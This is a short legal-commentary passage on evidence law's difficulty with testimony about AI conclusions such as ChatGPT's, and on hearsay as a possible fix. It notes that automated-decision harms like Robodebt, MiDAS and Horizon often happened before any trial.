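Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). He looks for a solution in hearsay law, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they state is true. One reason for excluding them is that nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker, and nobody can cross-examine ChatGPT in the usual sense either.

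Even a perfect rule about trial evidence would come too late for many people. Federal evidence rules don't govern arrest warrants or sentencing, and they don't bind state courts, where Lipps and Eric Loomis were charged. Lipps spent months in jail without a trial. Robodebt and MiDAS sent demands before any court was involved. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, some to avoid prison, so no jury heard evidence about Horizon in their cases.
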